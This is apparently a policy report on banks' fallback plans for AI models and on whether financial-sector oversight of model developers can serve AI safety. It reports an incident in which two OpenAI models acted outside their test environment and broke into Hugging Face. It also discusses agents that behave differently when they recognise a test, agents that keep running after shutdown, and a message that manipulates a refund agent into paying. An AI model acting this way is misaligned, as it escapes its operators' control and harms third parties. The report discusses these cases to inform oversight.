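The bank receives 4,000 disputes a day and has a team of 100, who each handle 44 a day with the assistant and 20 without it. If the assistant disappears, the team can handle only 2,000 a day, and the backlog grows by 2,000 a day. If the new model is working after one week, the backlog is 14,000, and the team, with spare capacity for 400 a day, needs 35 days to clear it. If the new model takes sixteen weeks, the backlog reaches 224,000 and would take about a year and a half to clear. A plan that works well for a scheduled retirement could therefore be useless in an emergency.

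### The acceptance test

Before switching, the bank has to decide how much accuracy it can give up. The *Gemini migration guide* advises customers to go live once the new model matches or exceeds the old one. That is sensible for a planned upgrade, but in an emergency a slightly worse model may be much better than none.

Suppose the bank accepts a drop in accuracy of up to 2 percentage points. It gives both models 2,000 past disputes with known correct outcomes and counts the disputes that only one model gets right. The new model fails at first, so staff rewrite the prompts and test it again on another 2,000 disputes. They need new cases because they have already adjusted the prompts to the first set.

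| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Only the old model is right | 140 | 100 |
| Only the new model is right | 80 | 90 |
| Loss of accuracy | 3.0 points | 0.5 points |
| Two standard errors | 1.5 points | 1.4 points |
| Largest plausible loss | 4.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Result | Fail | Pass |

The standard error is roughly the square root of the number of disputes where only one model is right, divided by the total number of disputes tested. For the second test it is √190 / 2,000, or 0.7 points. If the bank had tested only 200 disputes, with the same proportions, two standard errors would have been 4.4 points instead of 1.4, and the test would have been too imprecise to show that the new model was good enough.

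A loss of 0.5 points means 20 more wrong drafts a day, which staff might mostly catch. But the average could hide a serious problem. Suppose 100 disputes in the second set involve scams, in which a fraudster tricked the customer into paying. The old model gets 4 of these wrong and the new one 12. Scams are only 5% of the disputes but account for 8 of the 10 additional errors.

The bank could switch to the new model but leave scam cases to staff. Staff would then handle 200 disputes a day by hand, which takes ten people instead of about five. This would still cost much less than losing the assistant altogether.

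### Choosing a fallback from public benchmarks

A bank cannot run this test on every model on the market. It would have to vet each supplier before sending it any customer data, and new models come out faster than most banks could complete those checks. In *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (July 2026), Hudson of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia proposes using public test results to narrow the choice.

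The method combines 452 public benchmarks, covering 288 models, into scores for 38 areas of banking. It first assigns the benchmarks to types of work, such as processing information. For each type, it compares every pair of models on the benchmarks they share, and the model with the higher score gains rating points from the other, as in chess. A benchmark counts for more if it still separates the best models, and its weight also rises with the number of recent models that have results on it and with how new those models are. The ratings have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The score for a banking area is normally the plain average of the ratings for the types of work it involves.

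For each model it uses, a bank would then find the best model from a different provider and check how many points lower it scores. A fallback 2 points behind would be a much smaller compromise than one 10 points behind. If only one provider's models were good enough for several important tasks, the bank would also discover a concentration risk.

A bank can draw up a shortlist this way with little effort, but the bank with the dispute assistant would learn very little about how well a model handles disputes. The payments score covers only one type of work, processing information. The customer servicing score is meant to include resolving conflicts and negotiating, but no public benchmark in the collection tests that. The ratings also count only wins and losses, so a model that wins by 0.1 points gains as much as one that wins by 20.

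An established model's rating typically moves by up to 2 points when Hudson adds new data, so a 2-point gap could soon disappear. Hudson presents the scores as a screening tool and says any fallback would need its own operational, security and legal review.

The method also does not account for whether the fallback makes the same mistakes as the main model, which is more likely when both are very accurate. If many banks used the same public scores, they could all choose the same fallback.

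### When every exit plan names the same competitors

Suppose 200 banks of equal size use models from three developers. One developer, Alder, serves 120 of them, or 60% of demand, and its two competitors serve 50 and 30. Each of Alder's customers has tested an exit plan for switching to one of the competitors.

When one bank tests its exit plan, the combined load on Alder's competitors rises from 80 banks to 81, or by 1.25%. The test succeeds, and so do the other 119 banks' tests when they are run on different days. But if Alder fails and all 120 banks move at once, the load rises from 80 to 200, or 2.5 times its normal level.

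If the failed provider's share of demand is *s*, the others have to carry 1 / (1 − *s*) times their normal load.

| Failed provider's share | Load on the others |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times normal |
| 40% | 1.67 times normal |
| 60% | 2.5 times normal |
| 80% | 5 times normal |

If the two competitors normally run at 70% of capacity, they can serve about 114 banks in total (80 / 0.7). They would have room for 34 of Alder's customers, and the other 86 would have to wait. To take all 120, the competitors would normally have to leave 60% of their capacity idle, which they have no commercial reason to do. If every bank chose the larger competitor, perhaps because it came next in the public rankings, its load would rise from 50 banks to 170, or 3.4 times normal.

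In practice, developers also serve other industries, so the size of the problem depends on which customers have to leave. Suppose finance accounts for 5% of each developer's demand. If supervisors ordered only the banks to stop using Alder, its competitors' load would rise by 7.5% (0.05 × 60 / 40), which they could probably handle. If Alder failed, their load would again be 2.5 times normal, and banks would have to compete for capacity with Alder's customers in every other industry.

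A bank can pay a competitor of its model provider to reserve capacity. This works only if the competitor doesn't sell the same capacity to several banks on the assumption that they won't all need it at once. A single bank would struggle to check this, but a supervisor could add up the reservations in all the banks' contracts. The Bank of England says UK regulators also expect a CTP to consider whether its back-up site could cope with a sudden surge in demand. One model developer's failure would cause such a surge at its competitors, so regulators could reasonably ask a designated developer to test for it.

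### What each fallback costs and what it misses

Shelby divides AI systems into three classes. A firm can replace a substitutable system with another model within an acceptable time. If the firm loses a degradable system, it can continue with something simpler, such as fixed rules or manual work. An irreducible system has no workable fallback. A system's class depends mostly on what the firm has kept ready.

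| Fallback | Main cost | Failures it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| A second developer's model | A second contract, and keeping prompts and tests up to date for both models | A shortage of capacity when many banks switch, mistakes that both models make, and government restrictions on both developers |
| The same model on another cloud | A second cloud contract and connection | Faults in the model, retirement, and withdrawal by the developer or its government |
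| An open-weight model run in-house | Processors that may sit idle, plus security and specialist staff | Failure of the bank's own data centre, and flaws that the model shares with others |
| Older software | Keeping the rules and data connections current | Tasks it could never do, such as understanding a customer's message, and new kinds of fraud |
| Manual work | Enough trained staff, who need regular practice | High volumes and tasks that need an answer within seconds |

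Switching to the same model on another cloud probably takes the least work, since most of the prompts and tests still apply. But the clouds may be less separate than they look. Anthropic operates Claude on Microsoft Foundry and one of the two Claude services on Google Cloud, so a fault in its systems could plausibly affect both. Amazon, by contrast, operates Claude on Bedrock. Switching clouds would not have helped in June, when Fable 5 became unavailable everywhere.

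An open-weight model gives the best protection against withdrawal, and it may be less of a compromise than it used to be. In Hudson's data, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models narrowed substantially from January 2023 to June 2026, both for making decisions and for working with computers. The bank would still need enough processors for its full workload, and it couldn't rely on renting them from the cloud company that had just failed.

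A firm can fall back on older software only if somebody maintains it. Shelby gives the example of a firm that replaces its rules for monitoring transactions with a machine-learning model and then scraps the rules. Scrapping them turns a degradable system into an irreducible one, because the firm has nothing simpler to fall back on, even though the model hasn't changed.

The same can happen with people. Shelby argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". The bank with the dispute assistant would need 200 people to handle every dispute by hand, twice as many as it has now. Keeping 100 extra people in reserve would cost far more than preparing a second model. But the existing team could handle the most urgent half of the disputes for a week while the bank switched to a second model it had already prepared. The bank would need both, because the second model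 wouldn't be available on the first day and the team couldn't keep up for long.

Manual work would be much less useful as a fallback for payment screening, because staff cannot review millions of payments a day. A bank would need older software or a second model that could take over almost immediately.

### How often firms test their exits

There is very little public evidence on how often firms test their exit plans, and even less on plans for replacing a model. DORA requires sufficient testing but sets no interval. The PRA wants firms to test according to risk and as far as possible, which also lets them decide how often to test.

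In 2019, the PRA reviewed insurers' contingency plans for the failure of companies that administer their policies. It listed evidence that insurers had tested their key assumptions as a good practice. This suggests that some insurers had not tested them, but the PRA did not publish how many. The review is also seven years old and did not cover AI. Shelby calls fallbacks the most often neglected part of AI resilience, but gives no figures.

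ESMA's figure for second suppliers does not fill this gap, because a firm can list a supplier without ever having moved any work to it. Supervisors could learn more by asking each bank when it last switched a live service to its fallback, how long the switch took and how much accuracy the service lost.

They could also ask banks to test together. The PRA's good practices from 2019 include plans by insurers to cooperate if a shared supplier failed. Alder's 120 customers could do something similar by all sending a tenth of their requests to their fallbacks in the same hour. That would raise the competitors' load from the equivalent of 80 banks to 92, well within their capacity of 114. This would safely test whether the competitors' usage limits, contracts and support teams could cope with many banks arriving at once.

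## Whether these tools can serve AI safety oversight

AI safety oversight here means public authorities' efforts to prevent severe harm from an AI model's capabilities, its misuse, or a loss of human control over it. A model might help someone make a biological weapon, help criminals break into hospital computer systems, or act against its operators' instructions. Any of these could happen while every bank's service runs normally.

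Lawmakers designed critical third-party oversight to keep financial services running, but some of its tools might also help with AI safety. This matters most in the UK, which has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, because designation there would give regulators legal powers over a model developer.

### Two different aims

| | Critical third-party oversight | AI safety oversight |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Financial firms depend on a supplier | A model has dangerous capabilities |
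| What it covers | Systemic services for financial firms | Development, internal use and release to any customer |
| Whom it protects | Financial firms, their customers and the financial system | Anyone the model could harm |
| When it acts | Once firms depend on the service | Ideally before release |

The AI Act uses a capability trigger, presuming that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter (model weight) for each token (fragment of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. A developer can calculate this before it has any customers, whereas DORA's main threshold depends on how many financial firms already use a supplier.

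A third hypothetical developer, Cedar, has the world's most capable model but sells it only to drug companies. Alder has an older and weaker model that screens payments for four large banks. Financial regulators would have good reason to oversee Alder and none to oversee Cedar, while a safety authority would start with Cedar. The largest real developers might well come under both kinds of oversight. But a developer whose bank customers moved to a competitor could leave financial oversight without becoming any safer.

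The two aims can also conflict. Suppose Alder discovers that its model is much better at writing malicious software than its tests had suggested. A safety authority might want the model taken offline immediately, while a financial regulator might want it kept running so that four banks could keep screening payments. Both would be doing their jobs properly, so a law that gave one regulator both jobs would have to specify which takes priority.

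### An agent that broke into another company

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had acted on their own outside their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). OpenAI called it an unprecedented security incident. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that experts saw in it the familiar risks of losing control over advanced AI and of models being used for cyberattacks.

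If OpenAI had been a UK critical third party (CTP) at the time, the break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have counted as a CTP operational incident, because Hugging Face is not a financial firm and the public accounts do not mention any disruption to banks' services. OpenAI might still have had to tell the regulators about it under its general duty to be open with them. The regulators could then have argued that the next target might be a bank, and asked how OpenAI contains its agents during tests. That would stretch a regime that covers services to financial firms, and OpenAI could have challenged the request.

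Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, written for this kind of risk, already required developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Yet Brando Benifei, who was responsible for the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. OpenAI may not have broken the rules, since the duty applies only if the break-in counts as a serious incident. But his complaint suggests that officials cannot rely on a reporting duty alone to hear about such events first.

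### What each tool would do for safety

Incident reports would probably transfer best. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, already includes a version of them. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists the Code's deadlines as 2 to 15 days for the first report, depending on severity, every four weeks for updates, and within 60 days of the incident's resolution for the final report. A report lets other developers look for the same fault in their own models.

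Reporting incidents after they happen is of little use if the first one is a catastrophe, so a safety authority also needs reports of near-misses. The UK financial regulators receive near-misses only as combined figures, which makes sense for brief server faults. But an agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment should be reported individually, even if no customer noticed.

Standing access, in which the same supervisors talk to a company all year, could be the most valuable tool to borrow. A supervisor who meets Alder's engineers every month can notice that the safety team has shrunk or that a test has disappeared from the release checklist. An outsider who sees only the finished model would miss both. Financial regulators, however, have this access to oversee services to financial firms, and they would need a different legal basis to ask about a model Alder has not released.

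Reviews by outside experts have the same limit, though some would improve safety as a side effect. If the regulators commissioned a report on how Alder protects the banks' model from tampering, any resulting security improvements would also protect other models Alder kept on the same systems. A review of whether Alder's newest model could help someone make a weapon would be much harder to justify as oversight of payment screening.

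Scenario tests for resilience are designed to show whether a service would survive a failure, while those for safety are designed to show whether the model itself would cause harm. A clean result in a safety test can be weak evidence. If an agent has a probability *p* of breaking its instructions on each task, the chance of seeing no violations in 1,000 tests is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is still 5% when *p* is 0.3%. After 1,000 clean tests, Alder could not rule out a violation rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 violations a day if customers gave the agent a million tasks a day. Even this assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the agent behaves the same way when it recognises a test.

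A resilience-style rehearsal could still help with safety if Alder used it to practise an emergency shutdown. Alder would learn who can authorise the shutdown at 3am, how long it takes to stop every copy of an agent, and whether the agent has started tasks on other companies' systems that would keep running after the shutdown.

Change control would also need to cover more than changes to banks' services. Alder would have to test a new version before banks use it, but the riskiest moment for safety may come earlier, when Alder's staff first let the new model edit the company's code. Reversing a change also works less well for safety. Alder can restore the old version for its banks in minutes, but it cannot recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

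Change control that works well for banks can delay a safety fix. If a provider develops a new filter, like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5 in July, a safety authority would want it running as soon as possible. A bank would want time to test it first, and might see the extra blocked requests as a fall in quality.

Exit plans protect the customer who leaves, but they don't stop others from using the model. Suppose finance accounts for 5% of the demand for Alder's model. If every financial firm moved to a competitor because the model had become dangerous, the other 95% of demand would remain, and criminals could still use the model to attack hospitals.

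Exit plans have one indirect benefit for safety. If four banks cannot screen payments without Alder, a government will hesitate to order a dangerous model offline, and Alder can cite the banks' dependence in its defence. If the banks have shown that they can switch in an hour, the government can decide on safety grounds alone.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act has separate duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the legal definition of systemic risks, which are specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful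 manipulation among them. This use of "systemic" has little to do with the systemic services of a critical third party (CTP).

Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find. The duty covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. The duty goes well beyond DORA, although it is less clear how far the Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally.

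The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the details. Companies that sign it must send the AI Office a report on each model's risks before release and update the report as the risks change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has not signed. Meta must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in another way.

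These duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out its powers in order of severity:

1. It can demand documents and information (Article 91).
2. If these are not enough, or if its scientific advisers raise an alert about a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The developer must give access to the model, which can include source code (Article 92).
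3. It can require the developer to comply or reduce a risk and, in the most serious cases, to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it from the market (Article 93).

The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). For Alder, with a turnover of €7.3 billion, the maximum is €219 million, six times the most it could pay in daily penalties under DORA. The AI Office can also act when no bank uses the model, but it doesn't license models, so a developer can release one without its approval.

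The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler's firm represents developers before the AI Office, so this account comes from the companies' side.

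Some of the AI Office's new channels could collect information that financial supervisors also want. Employees of a developer can report violations securely. A company that builds an AI system on someone else's model can complain about the developer, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. The vendor of the complaints software could use this channel if Anthropic failed to give it the information that the Act requires. The Commission could tell the financial authorities about a pattern of such complaints, if its promise of confidentiality allowed.

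The EU amended the Act just before enforcement began. The new law is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that it came into force three days later and made the AI Office solely responsible for AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. However, national authorities keep their role in some areas, including financial institutions, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. A European bank's supervisor could therefore examine the bank's AI system while the AI Office examines the model inside it, and neither would automatically have the other's evidence.

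### Testing in the UK and vetting in the US

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Developers give the institute access voluntarily, and it has no legal power to demand access to a model or block a release.

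The financial regulators could compel a designated developer to cooperate, but they have few people who know how to test frontier models. The institute has such people but cannot compel anyone to cooperate. The regulators could ask the institute to help them design tests for the model that banks use, and the institute would learn how the model behaves in a live service. But Alder might share less with the institute voluntarily if it thought the results would go to a regulator that could give it orders.

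In September 2026, Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey called on governments to step up tests of frontier models before launch (Lyon, 2026, *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise*). *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (Harding, 2026) reports his view that powerful AI must be understood and controlled before governments turn to regulation. He also wanted a kill switch before regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). The Bank already oversees critical third parties, yet Bailey addressed governments, which suggests that he sees pre-release testing as separate from the job Parliament gave the Bank.

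The US government has gone further in practice, but with less public explanation. President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI in June 2026. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the resulting arrangement as licensing in all but name. By mid-October the administration still had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the AI Security Institute could lose early access to the American models it most needs to test.

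| Authority | Can it demand information? | Can it test before release? | Can it keep a model off the market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes | It receives signatories' risk reports before release, but has no general duty to test | Yes, for non-compliance or a serious systemic risk |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Yes, if the developer agrees | No |
| US government | Unclear | Apparently, but the framework is unpublished | In practice, as in June 2026 |
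| UK financial regulators, after designation | Yes, to oversee services to financial firms | Only to protect those services | They can restrict its supply to financial firms |

Of these authorities, only the US government has so far taken a leading model away from customers who were already using it. American vetting could prevent serious harm, but it is also a risk that a British bank's exit plan must cover. The bank might have more warning if the administration published its vetting criteria.

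### Supervising developers like banks

Some researchers want to regulate the companies that develop frontier models, as well as individual models and uses. Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023 that governments set safety standards for frontier AI and consider enforcing them through licences and supervisors. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for rules that apply to a whole company once its yearly spending on AI research, or another measure of its size, passes a threshold.

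Bank supervisors examine a bank's management, controls and finances as a whole rather than approving each loan, and they can intervene before the bank has broken a specific rule. For a model developer, similar supervision could mean regular meetings with the people who decide on releases, a named executive responsible for safety, and checks on who can access the model's weights. It would cover the developer's internal use of its models, because the supervisor would examine the company rather than a product. If supervision applied only above a spending threshold, a small company with an efficient method could build a dangerous model while staying below it.

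*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) makes a different argument for bringing developers into scope. It starts from the expectation that a regulated firm, such as a bank, knows and controls its risks. When a bank uses an AI agent, the bank sets the goal but the agent chooses how to reach it. The bank may not know about a risk because the developer kept it confidential, because the developer did not know either, or because it arose only when several companies' products interacted. Reed and colleagues would leave the bank with the main responsibility and give each supplier a share that reflects its knowledge and control.

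They also argue that supervision after the fact can no longer manage these risks. Suppose the payment-dispute assistant could issue refunds by itself and a fraudster found a message that always persuaded it to pay. If it handled 4,000 disputes a day, it could lose a great deal of money before anyone met to discuss the problem, and well before an annual review. The argument is weaker for slower harms, where an investigation can still lead to a repair in time. Microsoft helped fund the research, and as both a cloud company and a model developer it has an interest in how regulators divide responsibility.

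One good objection to bank-style supervision is the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to see things as the company does. The risk is high when most experts work for a few developers, and when a supervisor may hope to join one of them later. Standing access increases the risk because supervisors learn what counts as normal from the company's own staff. Rotating supervisors and using outside evaluators would help, but both would reduce the familiarity that makes standing access useful.

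Supervision can also give false assurance. Suppose a model provider's own tests miss 10 of every 100 dangerous flaws, and a supervisor's independent tests miss half of those, leaving 5 undetected. If the provider then cuts back its tests because the supervisor is also checking, and starts to miss 30, the number left undetected rises to 15, more than the 10 the provider missed alone before supervision began. A supervisor could guard against this by assessing the provider's tests first and treating its own as a sample.

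Expertise is scarce even in the EU, which has hired specialists for this work. Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, with 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. McNeil (2026) gives the same figure for the safety team in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. The AI Office can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts, but they cannot replace people who follow one company every day.

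Bank supervisors sometimes fail even with plenty of access and expertise. Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender popular with technology companies, collapsed in March 2023. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Worried customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day. According to the Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was, and they did not act forcefully enough on the problems they found.

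Silicon Valley Bank's collapse is a serious warning for AI because interest-rate risk is one of the oldest and best-measured risks in banking. Supervisors of a model developer would have no equally reliable measure of danger and fewer ways to repair the damage. The US government could guarantee the bank's deposits after it failed, but no guarantee would undo the release of a dangerous open-weight model. However, the collapse is weak evidence that supervision never works, since nobody counts the banks that supervisors kept from failing. It suggests that access should come with deadlines, so that a serious finding at Alder would automatically delay the next release until the company fixed the problem.

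### Where the two aims meet

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 says recent incidents have illustrated "the challenges in aligning and controlling both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics". Aligning an agent means getting it to pursue the goals its developers and users intend. The Bank says these challenges, along with the growing capabilities of agents and open-weight models, are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability.

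If the bank's dispute assistant issues refunds without authorization, a safety researcher would call this a control failure and a bank supervisor would call it an operational incident. Both would want to know whether the developer had tested that the agent stays within its limits. Financial regulators could therefore ask a designated developer about alignment without exceeding their powers, as long as they asked about the model that banks use for a systemic service, but they would still have no reason to ask about Cedar.

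Few agents have that much authority yet. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee considers their use in systemically important functions limited, but wants safeguards to develop as agents gain authority and independence. In the latest UK survey, 46% of firms that answered in full had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. These firms are worth watching because a bank could widen an agent's permissions much faster than regulators could designate its developer as a critical third party.

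The Bank's officials doubt that existing rules are enough. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) told central bankers in June that the next technology surprise should not become a test of financial stability. Milliken and Seers of Reuters report that she signalled for the first time that agents might need their own AI rules. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," she said, adding that a human was unlikely to be able to approve everything they did.

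Most of the practical work so far concerns cyberattacks. In the regulators' research, 88% of firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 stress test of operational resilience. In December 2026 the financial authorities also planned to rehearse their response to several AI-related incidents at once. Since July the Bank has run a forum where financial firms with access to advanced models share what they learn with regulators, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre.

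These measures prepare the financial system for dangerous models but don't change the models themselves. In a joint statement, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury say current frontier models can already do cyber work better, faster and at lower cost than a skilled practitioner. They say financial firms should fix flaws more quickly, control access to their systems and prepare to recover, but they ask nothing of the companies that make the models.

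In return, financial regulators may be able to help safety researchers find problems that arise across many agents or firms. Business Quarter reports the committee's concern that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each one did what its developer intended. Members of the Bank's AI Consortium likewise thought that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies could cause correlated failures between firms that use different models. A developer that tests one agent at a time would miss such problems, as would a bank that monitors only its own agents. Regulators who can compare many firms might notice them first, and could tell developers what conditions to test.
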